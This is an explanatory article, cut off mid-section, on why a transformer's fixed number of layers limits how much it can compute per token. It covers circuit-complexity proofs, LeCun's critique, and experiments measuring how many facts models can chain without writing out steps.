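# Fixed computation per pass and the limits of multi-step reasoning and planning in large language models

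## What does a language model compute before it writes each word?

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text by calculating which word is likely to come next, adding a word, and repeating the process with the longer text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all work this way. Nearly all of them use a design called the transformer, which researchers at Google introduced in 2017. A transformer passes its input through a series of processing stages called layers. The designers choose the number of layers before training begins, and a standard transformer uses the same number for every word it produces, regardless of how difficult the task is.

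The implications of this have been disputed since about 2021. A standard transformer cannot do more computation for a single word when a problem is hard, whereas a person can think for longer. Some critics concluded that language models could never plan or reason through many steps. Others replied that a model can take far more steps if it writes them down.

### From text to the next token

Models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "unbelievable" might become "un", "believ" and "able". Every token in the vocabulary has its own vector, a list of several thousand numbers, and the model begins by replacing each token in the text with its vector. Each layer in turn then revises these vectors.

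A standard layer has two parts, as Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, describe it. The first part is attention, which lets each position in the text draw on other positions. For every position the model computes a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v. It compares the query at position i with the keys at all positions j up to and including i, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and sums the values with those weights:

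output at i = Σ aᵢⱼ vⱼ (over all j ≤ i), with aᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. In "Marie lost her keys, so she", the position of "she" can put most of its weight on "Marie". The second part is a small feed-forward network, which applies the same calculation to each position separately. Both parts add their results to the existing vectors, and the next layer starts from the sums.

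After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one token. This single run through all the layers is called a forward pass. The software then appends the new token to the text and runs the model again. *Contra LeCun on "Autoregressive LLMs are doomed"*, an online reply to the computer scientist Yann LeCun, a prominent critic of these models, argues that no hidden state of mind carries over between passes, because each pass computes a function of the text so far. In practice the software stores the keys and values of earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them, but these are fully determined by the text, so a fresh run over the same text would reproduce them.

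All these calculations depend on the model's parameters, which are numbers set during training. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations* (2025) explains that the training process hides the last word of a text fragment, has the model predict it, and adjusts the parameters when the prediction is wrong. After training, the parameters do not change in ordinary use.

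### Much work, few serial steps

Computations with the same amount of arithmetic can differ in how many steps must wait for earlier results. A thousand separate additions can happen at once on enough hardware. But suppose a computation squares a number, keeps the remainder after dividing by some large number, and repeats this on the result a thousand times. Each squaring needs the previous result, and nobody knows a general shortcut. Steps that must wait like this are called serial steps, and the depth of a computation is the number of serial steps it allows.

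A forward pass does an enormous amount of computation in relatively few sequential steps. Each layer must wait for the previous one to finish, but within a layer the model can process all positions of the prompt at once. A longer prompt therefore adds parallel work, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of the text's length, but the number of layers stays the same.

A model also cannot gain depth by passing results from one position to the next. Layer 12 at the latest position can read what layer 11 produced at any earlier position, but not what layer 40 produced there. A result computed in a later layer can reach earlier layers only if the model writes it out as a token, which then becomes part of the input.

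A model with 70 billion parameters and, say, 80 layers performs about 140 billion operations per token, because each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. If a user types "2+2=", the model returns "4" after one pass through the 80 layers. Suppose the user then pastes in a chess position and asks for only the winning move. The position may take up 60 tokens where the sum took four, so the model performs about 8.4 trillion operations on the prompt instead of 560 billion. But it processes those tokens in parallel, so the first token of the move still comes after one pass through the same 80 layers. This is true whether checkmate is one move away or nine, whereas a conventional chess program can spend an hour searching the harder position.

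The figure of 140 billion is approximate. Attention requires somewhat more computation for a token at the end of a long document than for one at the start of a short one. Many current models also use a mixture-of-experts design. Yuan and colleagues note that this design activates only a small fraction of the parameters for each input, so only the active parameters count toward the figure. Each layer contains several dependent operations, so the true number of serial steps is a fixed multiple of 80, and none of these details makes the pass longer for a harder question.

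If the model first writes a thousand tokens of analysis, it runs a thousand passes, each of which can use the tokens before it, for a total of 140 trillion operations and 80,000 layers in sequence. The intermediate steps a model writes before its answer are called a chain of thought. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of prompting methods, describes a similar technique, the scratchpad, as a way to offload multi-step computation into tokens that anyone can observe. A reasoning model is a language model trained, usually by rewarding correct answers, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Latent reasoning stays inside the activations (the vectors that the layers pass along) and leaves no written trace. A model that names its chess move immediately can use only latent reasoning.

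In this debate, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. Brittleness means failing on a problem that differs only slightly, or only in length, from problems the model solves.

### How the complaint arose

In *Show Your Work*, Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) asked why models that could write short programs could not predict what those programs would output. They suggested that this was at least partly because the models had to answer in one forward pass. Each pass has a fixed number of layers and a fixed amount of computation, so a model cannot do more computation on a harder problem within that pass. They proposed letting the model write its intermediate results into a scratchpad, without changing its architecture.

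LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning and was then chief AI scientist at Meta, drew a more pessimistic conclusion. In *Objective-Driven AI*, the slides for a talk at MIT in July 2023, LeCun (2023) wrote that language models have a "constant number of computational steps between input and output", and that they "do not really reason" and "do not really plan". On the same slide, he wrote that humans and many animals can perform chains of reasoning of unlimited length. LeCun (2024) repeated the criticism in a Harvard lecture of the same title the following March, and added that the models lack common sense. In an earlier position paper, LeCun (2022) had also argued that current models manage only "very limited forms of reasoning". He gave a different reason there, which was that they lack internal variables that they could adjust while searching for a good course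 of action.

The fullest version is in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, also from March 2024. LeCun calls the reasoning of language models primitive because the computation per token is constant. The computation for an answer can be calculated in advance by multiplying the size of the network by the number of tokens, whether the question is simple, complicated or impossible to answer. LeCun objects that people spend more time on harder problems. A strong chess player can beat a beginner without deliberate thought, but has to stop and consider the options against an equal.

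This is accurate for one token, but LeCun grants that the total computation for an answer is proportional to the number of tokens produced, so a model that writes more computes more. That exception looked minor in early 2024, because chatbots mostly answered straight away or after a few lines of working. OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, that September. LeCun's later wording is narrower. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he says that there is "no search in a pure LLM", but allows that some systems that are no longer pure LLMs do search, by generating many candidate answers and having a second network rate them.

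The same slides make a separate argument that is often confused with this one. If every token has a probability e of leaving the set of correct answers, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% per token, that is about 37% after 100 tokens. The formula assumes that errors are independent and that later tokens cannot repair earlier ones. It implies that longer answers are more likely to go wrong, whereas the argument from constant computation implies that they give the model more computation to use.

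In 2023 contributors to online forums restated the complaint in terms of computational complexity, the study of how the work a problem requires grows with its size. Processing n tokens takes a transformer on the order of n² operations. The model must therefore fail at some size on any problem whose work grows faster than that, such as n³ or n⁴, unless it writes out intermediate steps. One contributor compared predicting the last word of "the United States of ___" with predicting the result of applying SHA-1, a function that scrambles data for security purposes, 500 times to a short string. A model does the same amount of computation for both. The contributor also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model that year, multiply a 3-by-3 matrix by itself. It succeeded when it wrote out the steps but got every entry wrong when it gave only the result.

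Nye and colleagues had given the same n² bound in a footnote two years earlier, but cautioned that its practical relevance was unclear, since a large model might in effect memorize the answers for all inputs up to a certain size. Other forum users pointed out that the bound describes how computation grows with input size and doesn't show that a model must fail at any particular size, because a bigger model can do more computation. The matrix test supports their point. Squaring a 3-by-3 matrix takes 27 multiplications, which can all happen at once, so neither the amount of work nor the depth of a large model can explain the failure. More likely, the model had not learned in training to carry out that procedure within its layers.

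The hash function is a much better example. SHA-1 processes a short string in 80 rounds, each of which needs the result of the previous one, so applying it 500 times takes 40,000 consecutive rounds. With no known shortcut, a model with 80 layers would have to fit 500 rounds into every layer. The forum argument was right that there is a limit, but it was based on total work, when the main constraint in a forward pass is depth.

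### The equation that GPT-4 could not fix

In March 2023 Sébastien Bubeck, then at Microsoft Research, gave a talk at MIT on tests of GPT-4. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and writer, reported a year later that Bubeck's team had given the model the equation 7*4 + 8*8 = 92 and asked it to change one number on the left so that the total became 106. The total has to rise by 14, which is two more sevens, so the 4 must become a 6. GPT-4 confidently gave a wrong answer. It also failed to write a sensible poem whose last line reversed its first. The poem opened with "I heard his voice across the crowd", so its last line had to be "Crowd the across voice his heard I."

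According to Newport, such tasks require simulating the future. To pick the right number, one has to try out the effect of changing it, and to open the poem well, one has to have the last line in mind. Newport argued that language models are static and feedforward and cannot iterate, so no increase in size or training would ever let them truly plan. A reader objected in the comments that this holds only for a single token. Each output token joins the input of the next pass, which creates a loop, and a user can tell ChatGPT to draw up a plan and then carry it out.

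The objection is sound, and the equation is also weak evidence that the model lacks depth. There are four numbers one could change, and testing each takes a subtraction and a division. The tests don't depend on each other, and only one gives a whole number, so the computation is short and partly parallel. The poem is a better test of looking ahead, because the model has to choose the first line to fit a line it hasn't written yet.

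*GPT-4 Can't Reason* (2023) also found the model unreliable at elementary addition and multiplication, and called it naive to expect general-purpose language models to succeed at planning. Quanta Magazine reports that when Nouha Dziri's team at the Allen Institute for AI tested GPT-4 in early 2023, it multiplied three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time and four-digit numbers 4% of the time. All of these examples come from one model in 2023, before reasoning models were on the market, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

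The argument about architecture still applies even though the examples are outdated, because standard transformers still have a fixed number of layers. It combines three claims, which LeCun summarized in a few lines on his MIT slide. The first is that a single forward pass is too shallow for some problems. Critics infer the other two from this, that language models cannot plan and that their apparent reasoning is not real.

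Whether a pass is too shallow is at least partly a mathematical question, so proofs can help answer it. The conclusion about planning also assumes that useful plans take more serial steps than a pass contains and that a model cannot spread the work over many passes. Experiments can test both assumptions. The conclusion about reasoning depends on what "reasoning" means. If it means a dependable way of reaching correct answers, test results could settle the question. LeCun means something closer to a search inside the system for the best answer, and a test score alone would not show that such a search had taken place.

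## What can a fixed number of layers provably not compute?

To prove that a forward pass is too shallow for a problem, theorists count serial steps exactly using Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a loop-free network of gates, each of which takes in bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. An AND gate outputs 1 if all its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one input is 1, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, so it can count in one step.

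A circuit's size is how many gates it has, and its depth is how many gates a signal passes through on the longest route from input to output. Gates that don't need each other's results can work at the same time, so depth measures the number of serial steps. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so to cover a whole problem, theorists use a family with one circuit for every input length n and ask how fast size and depth must grow with n. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) argue in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* that circuits suit transformers better than the older classification of languages by grammars does, because a transformer also works in a fixed number of parallel stages.

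### Three classes of problems

TC0 contains the problems that constant-depth circuits can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates with any number of inputs. The size of these circuits may grow as a polynomial in the input length n, such as n³, but their depth must stay the same. NC1 circuits have no majority gates and at most two inputs per gate, but their depth may grow with the logarithm of n, which rises by a fixed amount each time the input length doubles. P contains every problem that an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps, even if each step depends on the previous one.

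| Class | Depth | Typical problems |
|---|---|---|
| TC0 | constant | counting, sorting, multiplication, division |
| NC1 | grows with log n | tracking shuffles of five objects, evaluating logical formulas |
| P | may grow as a polynomial in n | evaluating circuits, finding the best policy in a Markov decision process |

Each class contains the one above it. Most theorists believe each is also strictly larger, but nobody has proved it. Kolaitis and Sengupta point out that even TC0 and P could still turn out to be equal. Most of the limits in this section therefore rest on a conjecture.

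Constant depth is less restrictive than it sounds. Multiplication is in TC0, as He, Fan and colleagues (2026) note in *Ceiling of a Task*, so constant-depth circuits can do it. The depth limit therefore can't explain why GPT-4 got most four-digit multiplications wrong in 2023.

### Why one pass stays inside TC0

The central result comes from *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023), which proved that circuits in TC0 can reproduce the forward pass of any transformer with a fixed number of layers, provided the number of bits the transformer stores at each position grows no faster than the logarithm of the input length.

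The proof starts from the fact that a string of c·log n bits has only n^c possible values. Any function of such a string, however complicated, therefore fits into a lookup table with a polynomial number of entries, and a circuit of depth 3 can implement the table. The circuit has a level of NOT gates, a level of AND gates that each recognize one entry, and a level of OR gates that output the result.

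Now take one layer of the transformer. For every pair of positions, a table gives the attention score, and all pairs can go at once. A circuit then adds up the scores to find the total that normalizes them. Threshold circuits can add n numbers, with the usual rounding, in some constant depth d₊. A second set of tables multiplies each value by its weight, a second addition sums the results, and a last table applies the feed-forward network. Each layer thus takes three tables and two additions, or 9 + 2d₊ levels of gates. With three more levels for turning tokens into vectors, a transformer with L layers needs a circuit of depth

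3 + (9 + 2d₊) · L

The length of the text does not appear in this formula. A longer text makes the circuit wider but no deeper.

The theorem assumes that the number of layers is fixed, the precision is limited, and the model does not read its own earlier output. Merrill and Sabharwal state that a model that does read its earlier output falls outside their setup, so the theorem covers a single pass and not a chain of thought.

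The limit on precision matters because earlier theorists had shown that a transformer with unlimited precision could run any algorithm. Unlimited precision is unrealistic, since hardware stores numbers in 16 or 32 bits. If the precision stays constant as the text grows, the model falls into a weaker class, AC0, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta. AC0 consists of constant-depth circuits without majority gates, which cannot determine whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. Making the model wider does not help much either. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) shows that a constant-depth transformer stays in TC0 even if both its width and its precision grow as a polynomial in n.

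Developers can train transformers on enormous amounts of text because the hardware processes all positions at once, but the same property keeps the computation shallow. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any equally parallel architecture would have similar limits, though they call this idea speculative.

### Tracking five objects

Suppose five cups stand in a row, and a list of instructions rearranges them. One instruction might swap the first two cups, and another might move the last cup to the front. Working out where each cup ends up is called the word problem for the group S5. There are only 120 possible arrangements, and it is easy to follow the instructions one at a time.

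David Barrington proved in 1989 that tracking five objects through a list of shuffles is complete for NC1, which means that any problem in NC1 can be translated into such a list. If constant-depth threshold circuits, the class TC0, could solve this problem for lists of every length, they could solve everything in NC1, and the two classes would be equal. Most theorists believe the classes differ. If they do, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can track five objects through lists of every length, whatever its size or training.

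If the order of the instructions makes no difference, as with turns of a dial, a circuit only has to count how often each one occurs. Order does matter when shuffling three or four objects, but mathematicians can break those shuffles into a few stages that each require only counting. Five is the smallest number of objects for which this fails, because the 60 shuffles that consist of an even number of swaps, known as A5, can't be broken down this way.

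Shuffling cups is a simple case of state tracking, which means working out the state of something after a series of changes. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) gives chess as a natural example, since each move changes the position. It also describes code in which predicting the next token requires following the values of variables through many lines. It concludes that, if TC0 and NC1 differ, fixed-depth transformers cannot follow the values through arbitrarily many lines.

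The argument so far shows only that a model must fail on some lists, so it could still be right on nearly all of them. He and colleagues close this gap for A5 with a result that Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola proved in 2013. Under a slightly stronger version of the same conjecture, the accuracy of any fixed-depth model on random lists falls to 1 in 60, the same as guessing, once the lists are long enough. This is because any list can be disguised as a random one. Between each pair of neighboring shuffles, one inserts a random shuffle and its reverse, which cancel out, and then merges each of the two with the original shuffle next to it. With another random shuffle at each end, the new list is completely random, but anyone who knows the inserted shuffles can recover the answer to the original. If a circuit did even slightly better than guessing on random lists, one could run it on many disguised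 copies of a hard list in parallel and combine the results into a reliable answer.

He and colleagues also trained small transformers on the task. They supplied the correct running answer at every position during training, so a lack of feedback cannot explain the failures. Without written steps, models with two layers could follow about 8 shuffles, those with four layers about 30, and those with eight about 110.

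The same team gave A5 problems in words to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. When the models had to answer without writing out steps, none scored above 3% on lists of 4 to 16 shuffles, where guessing gives 1.7%. But they did just as badly on a version where the order of operations doesn't matter, which is in TC0. The complexity barrier therefore can't explain their failure at four steps. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (2026) likewise warns that a bound on arbitrarily long inputs does not establish why a model makes errors on finite ones.

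### Formulas, networks and plans

Evaluating a logical formula such as "(true and false) or (not false)" is also complete for NC1 when the formula can have any length. If the conjecture used for the shuffles is true, a fixed-depth transformer cannot evaluate all such formulas.

Graph connectivity is the problem of deciding whether a path leads from one point to another in a network of points and links. Many chains of reasoning have this form. If each link means that one statement implies another, finding a path amounts to finding a proof. The problem is complete for LOGSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with very little working memory. If the links have a direction, it is complete for a class at least as large. The proof that a fixed number of layers cannot solve it assumes that TC0 and LOGSPACE differ. Because LOGSPACE contains NC1, this conjecture is weaker, and therefore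 safer, than the conjecture that TC0 and NC1 differ.

The hardest problems in P are called P-complete. If constant-depth circuits could solve one of them, they could solve every problem in P. The standard example is computing a circuit's output from a list of its gates, their connections and the input bits. The obvious method is to work through the gates in order, and no one knows a general way to skip most of them. Merrill and Sabharwal also give the example of deciding whether a set of rules of the form "if A and B, then C" is consistent with a set of facts.

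Planning under uncertainty is another example. A Markov decision process consists of states, the actions available in each state, the probability that each action leads to each other state, and a reward for each step. The task is to find the policy, or rule for choosing actions, that earns the most reward on average. The usual method works backward from the end, since the best action with ten steps to go depends on what each state is worth with nine steps to go. Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that this problem is P-complete. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025), Liu, Preechakul and colleagues constructed decision processes in which even carrying out a nearly optimal policy is inherently serial.

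These results support LeCun's claim that a single pass is too shallow for some planning, but they concern the worst case. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a parallel method may solve most instances that come up in practice, and that an approximate answer may be good enough. Planning also gets easier when each action has only one possible outcome and the problem lists every state. Finding a plan then means finding a path through a network, which is the graph connectivity problem again.

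Merrill and Sabharwal also list general AI planning, in which each action has preconditions and effects. This limit does not depend on a conjecture, because general planning is complete for PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, and a classical theorem shows that PSPACE is strictly larger than LOGSPACE, which contains TC0. But theorists also expect ordinary computers to need exponential time on such problems, so we learn little about transformers in particular from this result.

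### How far modest depth goes

A model can combine shuffles in pairs instead of processing them one at a time. Given 16 shuffles, it can combine the first with the second, the third with the fourth, and so on, which leaves eight. The next rounds leave four, two and one, so four rounds are enough. 1,024 shuffles take 10 rounds, and a million take 20. This works because two shuffles in a row are equivalent to a single shuffle, and a table with 120 × 120 = 14,400 entries holds the result for every pair.

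Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, proved that transformers can carry out this method. Their result covers every regular language, meaning every set of strings that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognize. For strings of length n, a transformer with

4⌈log₂ n⌉ + 5

layers is enough, where the brackets mean rounding up. By this formula, 32 layers can handle strings of up to 64 symbols and 80 layers up to 262,144. (The paper's own figures, 107 and 440,000, ignore the rounding.) A model of ordinary depth could therefore track five cups through a longer list of instructions than almost anyone would ever give it.

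To decide connectivity in a network of n points, 2⌈log₂ n⌉ + 18 layers are enough. In each round, the model doubles the length of the paths it has found by checking whether two of them meet at a common point. This covers 128 points with 32 layers and about 2.1 billion with 80. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space, which is about two million for 128 points. A model that accepts a million tokens would run out of space at about 99 points, so the length of the text limits this method before the depth does. The construction also lets some parts of the model read later positions, which standard language models cannot do.

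Training may not find suitable parameters even when they exist. Merrill and Sabharwal tested this with transformers of 6 to 24 layers, trained on sequences of up to 1,024 A5 shuffles. They measured the longest sequence each model could track with at least 95% accuracy, and found that tracking n shuffles took about 4.8 · log₂ n − 15.8 layers. Doubling the sequence length therefore takes about five more layers, close to the four in the theoretical formula. Adding width helped far less, and in six-layer models each doubling of the width added only about seven shuffles. If both trends held, tracking 300 shuffles would take 24 layers at normal width, or six layers with a width of about 200 trillion. The eight-layer models of He and colleagues tracked about 110 shuffles, where the depth trend predicts 31, so the details of training also matter.

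The theorem about TC0 is therefore compatible with excellent performance on shuffles at any practical length. It only implies that the number of layers has to grow, and for this problem it can grow very slowly. (Looped transformers, which repeat some of their layers, are one way to let it grow.)

### A bound that needs no conjecture

*On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) proved, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a single transformer layer cannot compose two functions if their domain is larger than the layer's parameters allow. Answering "Who is the father of Marie's teacher?" requires such a composition, because one has to look up the teacher first and then the teacher's father. Extending such proofs to deeper models was difficult. The best known lower bounds on TC0 circuits are too weak to rule anything out for a transformer, because simulating even one attention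 layer with such a circuit takes more connections than the bounds cover.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, found a way around this by using the order in which language models read. In their task, the prompt contains L tables, each of which represents a function. The answer from one table, together with a number from a query, determines which entry to look up in the next:

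i₁ = z₁(i₀), then i₂ = z₂(w₁, i₁), i₃ = z₃(w₂, i₂) and so on up to i_L

Here z₁ to z_L are the tables, i₀ is the starting value, and the numbers w come from the query. The prompt starts with the last table and ends with the query, so when the model processes that table, it cannot yet determine which entry will matter.

The proof treats the tables and the query as players who exchange messages, with one round for each layer. The size of the model limits the length of the messages. If the tables are long enough, two different versions of the last table must lead to identical messages even though they require different answers, so the model gets at least one of them wrong. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model with L layers must fail whenever

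H · d · p ≤ n^(2^(−4L))

where H is the number of attention heads (separate attention calculations) in each layer, d is the length of the vectors each head uses, p is the number of bits per number, and n is the length of the prompt. With one more layer, a very small model can solve the task.

Because the exponent 2^(−4L) is tiny, the inequality guarantees failure only for extremely long prompts. Solving for n gives n ≥ (Hdp)^(2^(4L)). Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that Meta released in 2024, has 32 layers and 32 heads with vectors of length 128. At 16 bits per number, Hdp is 65,536. For a model of that width with a single layer, the bound would apply from 65,536^16 = 2^256 tokens, or about 10^77. With all 32 layers, it applies from about 10^(1.6 × 10^39) tokens.

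The explicit table sizes in the proof give a shorter prompt than the theorem's rounded bound, about 10^(3 × 10^31) tokens, but the difference doesn't matter in practice. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, did the same calculation for two other models and found that the bound takes effect at 10^(10^34.4) tokens for Qwen-2.5-7B (28 layers) and 10^(10^77.8) tokens for Qwen-2.5-32B (64 layers). Kurtulush concludes that the bound does not apply at any length that could physically exist.

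The result is still important as theory because it proves that an extra layer can exponentially reduce the size a model needs. But it gives no reason to expect failure on any prompt that a person could write. The task is also unusually awkward. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) points out that its functions take two arguments, which makes it more complicated than plain composition, where each answer alone determines the next look-up. Chen and colleagues also show that a transformer whose positions can read later text as well as earlier text needs only about log L layers, so much of the difficulty comes from being unable to read later text.

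A stronger bound applies to state-space models, an alternative to transformers that carries a fixed-size summary through the text. *On the Expressive Power and Limitations of Multi-Layer SSMs* (2026) proves that a model with L layers can compose L + 3 functions over a domain of N values only if d²p is at least proportional to N/L³. This requirement falls with the cube of the depth, so unlike the transformer bound, it does not vanish for deep models.

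### Is every reasoner limited in this way?

One can object that these limits are not special to language models. No person could follow a million shuffles in their head, and every laptop has finite memory. He and colleagues also note that, for any single input length, a large enough circuit can store all the answers. A theorem about inputs of unlimited length would then apply to transformers only in the trivial sense that it applies to every real system.

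This objection is largely right for shuffles, formulas and connectivity. Theorists let the input length grow without limit to see how much depth a problem needs, and for these problems a few dozen layers can handle long inputs. A model that fails on ten shuffles fails for some other reason, such as not having learned the method.

The objection is much weaker for P-complete problems, because combining steps in pairs no longer helps. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that even transformers whose depth grows as a power of log n cannot solve these problems unless P equals NC, the class of problems that circuits of such depth can solve. Most theorists believe that P and NC differ. Evaluating a long circuit and finding the best policy in a Markov decision process are both P-complete. For repeated hashing, the example from the online forums, combining steps probably doesn't help either, although nobody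 has proved this. Two shuffles combine into one of only 120 possibilities, but two rounds of SHA-1 combine into a function on 2^160 possible states, which nobody knows how to write down compactly.

Even small problems of this kind can be deep. A circuit with 1,000 gates fits into a prompt of several thousand tokens, and its longest path may run through 500 of them. A person could evaluate it by hand in an afternoon, and a laptop in far less than a second. Both can take more steps when the path is longer, whereas a single forward pass has a fixed number of steps. If the conjectures hold, the theorems establish that the required depth grows quickly with the size of the problem, but not the size at which a particular model fails. Nobody has proved, for example, that a model with 80 layers must fail at 1,000 gates.

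## How many facts can a model chain together without writing anything down?

The proofs do not establish the size at which a particular model fails, so researchers have to measure it. A simple test is a question such as "What element has the atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died?" The model has to recall that Nikola Tesla died at 86, and then that element 86 is radon. Each look-up counts as a hop, so this is a two-hop question. A model that first writes "Tesla died at 86" has only one look-up left, so the test requires an immediate answer.

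A right answer doesn't prove that the model made both hops. If the question asks for the spouse of the performer of "Imagine", a model may answer "Yoko Ono" because many texts mention Ono near the song's title, without ever working out that the performer is John Lennon. It may also guess a famous name. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, tried to remove such cases from a set of 82,020 two-hop questions based on Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked each model two shortened versions of each question, in this example "the spouse of the performer" and "the spouse of Imagine", and discarded the question if either version produced the right answer. This removed 10% to 14% of the questions, depending on the model.

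Testing models on invented facts ensures that they haven't memorized the facts as a pair. In experiments last updated in November 2025, researchers further trained (fine-tuned) Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o on made-up facts. The models failed to combine two made-up facts, but they could combine a made-up fact with a real one. No earlier text could have contained that combination, so the models must have made both hops. The failure on two made-up facts is harder to interpret, because models seem to handle facts from brief fine-tuning differently from those learned in pretraining, the main stage of training on huge amounts of general text. Tests can therefore overstate the ability if they use famous facts, which may have appeared together in the training text, and understate it if they use invented ones.

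### Why the second hop can come too late

Biran and colleagues studied six open models with 32 to 80 layers, all released by 2024. To find out in which layer a model identifies the performer, they copied the vector at the end of "the performer of Imagine" from one layer. They then substituted it for a placeholder at the end of a different prompt, which listed names with short descriptions. If the model then described John Lennon, the vector must already have contained his identity.

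In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate answer first appeared at the end of the first hop, around layer 8 on average, for questions the model got right. The final answer appeared around layer 17, at the last token of the question. Biran and colleagues blocked attention between these two positions and looked for traces of the intermediate answer at the last token. They found that the information mostly travels in the middle layers. Their method could read the intermediate answer at the end of the first hop in only 41% to 78% of cases. In the rest, either the method missed it or the model took another route.

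A model can fail to chain two facts even with 40 layers, which should be enough for two look-ups, because it stores facts in the parameters of particular layers and runs those layers in a fixed order. Suppose the link from Lennon to Ono is stored in layer 12. If the model identifies Lennon by layer 8, it can still use the link. If it takes until layer 15, layer 12 has already run, and the model can answer only if a later layer holds another copy.

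Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions where a model answered each hop correctly on its own but failed the combined question. They copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same position and ran the model from there. This "back-patching" lets the intermediate answer pass through the layers that hold the needed fact. It produced the right answer for 32% to 66% of these questions, depending on the model and the position.

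These figures are upper limits on what the method could achieve in practice, because a question counted as solved if any choice of layers worked. A 32-layer model offers nearly 500 choices, so a few successes may be luck. Still, the models already had the facts they needed, and rerunning some layers was often enough to connect those facts.

### Two, three and four hops

A test from January 2026 combines real facts in ways that no one would have written about. The first hop produces a number, such as the age at which someone died, the atomic number of an element or a state's number of seats in the US House of Representatives. The second hop uses the number to find an element, the state that joined the union in that position, or the winner of a Nobel Prize or an Oscar in a given year. A third hop might ask for the state's flower or the winner's year of birth. The test avoids phrases like "the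 17th US president", which a model may treat as another name for Andrew Johnson. A model that always gave the most common answer to each type of question would score below 5%.

| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

On four hops, every model scored at or near chance. If each hop had the same, independent chance of success, 60% on two hops would imply about 46% on three and 36% on four. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than that, and so did Claude Opus 4, for which the same calculation gives 17% on three hops. Accuracy therefore falls faster than independent errors would explain. This would be expected if models run out of suitable layers, but the evidence is only suggestive because the longer questions also draw on different facts.

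A related experiment better separates the effect of serial steps from the effect of the number of facts. When a question asked for the sum of two facts, which a model can look up in parallel, Gemini 3 Pro got 89% right and Claude Opus 4.5 got 86%. When the question asked for the element whose atomic number equals such a sum, the scores fell to 36% and 7%. Adding one look-up that depended on the sum caused most of the drop, even though naming an element from its atomic number is easy on its own.

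These results also contradicted a January 2023 prediction by the AI researcher Leo Gao that models would still be unable to combine facts in this way without a chain of thought by 2026. One of Gao's test questions asked for the sum of uranium's atomic number and the age at which the mathematician Leonhard Euler died. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each answered it correctly 128 times out of 128.

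The scores for Gemini 3 Pro are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. The tester started the model's reply for it and counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. This unusual setup may have lowered the score, but there is also a small chance that the model sometimes reasoned without the software reporting it. Scores also depend on how well known the facts are. Claude Opus 4 rose from 31% to 52% on two hops when the facts were better known, so some of the apparent failures to chain facts are failures to recall them.

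### When the prompt contains the facts

Putting all the necessary facts in the prompt removes recall from the test. In the January 2026 experiments, Claude Opus 4.5 received a table for each hop, such as a list of years and Nobel Prize winners. When the prompt repeated the question and the tables, the model answered every two-hop and three-hop question correctly and more than 75% of the four-hop questions. A chain of four dependent look-ups therefore fits into its forward pass. This supports the explanation from back-patching, since attention can find an entry in the prompt from many layers, whereas a memorized fact may be available in only a few.

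Smaller models can fail to combine facts even when the prompt states them. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters on one or two trillion tokens of web text. Each test prompt gave the birth years of three people and then linked other people to them, for instance by stating that Bob and Ann share a birth year. The model then had to complete a sentence with Bob's birth year. Guessing among the three years gives 33% accuracy. Most models scored near that level, and the transformers with 8 billion parameters reached only about 50%. Adding 500 tokens of unrelated text to the prompt removed most of even that advantage.

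The likely cause is that ordinary web text does little to teach a model the skill until it is larger or has trained for longer. The largest models had 32 layers and the answer was in the prompt, so neither depth nor the location of stored facts can explain the result. Allen-Zhu thinks developers should include examples of such reasoning early in pretraining, because later training tends to sharpen skills that a model already has. In the same research program, models with under 100 million parameters show differences in multi-hop reasoning when they train on exercises designed for the purpose.

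The results for Claude Opus 4.5 are compatible with those for these models. Allen-Zhu tested models straight after pretraining that were far smaller than leading models and trained on far less data, and says larger models may well learn the skill. The experiments show that a model's failure on two hops is weak evidence about what the transformer design can do.

### Why meaningless tokens help

The scores in the table above for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4 come from prompts that ended with filler tokens (tokens without useful content), in this case the numbers from 1 to 300. Without them, Gemini 3 Pro scored 46% instead of 60% on two hops and 18% instead of 34% on three. Claude Opus 4 scored 17% instead of 31% on two hops.

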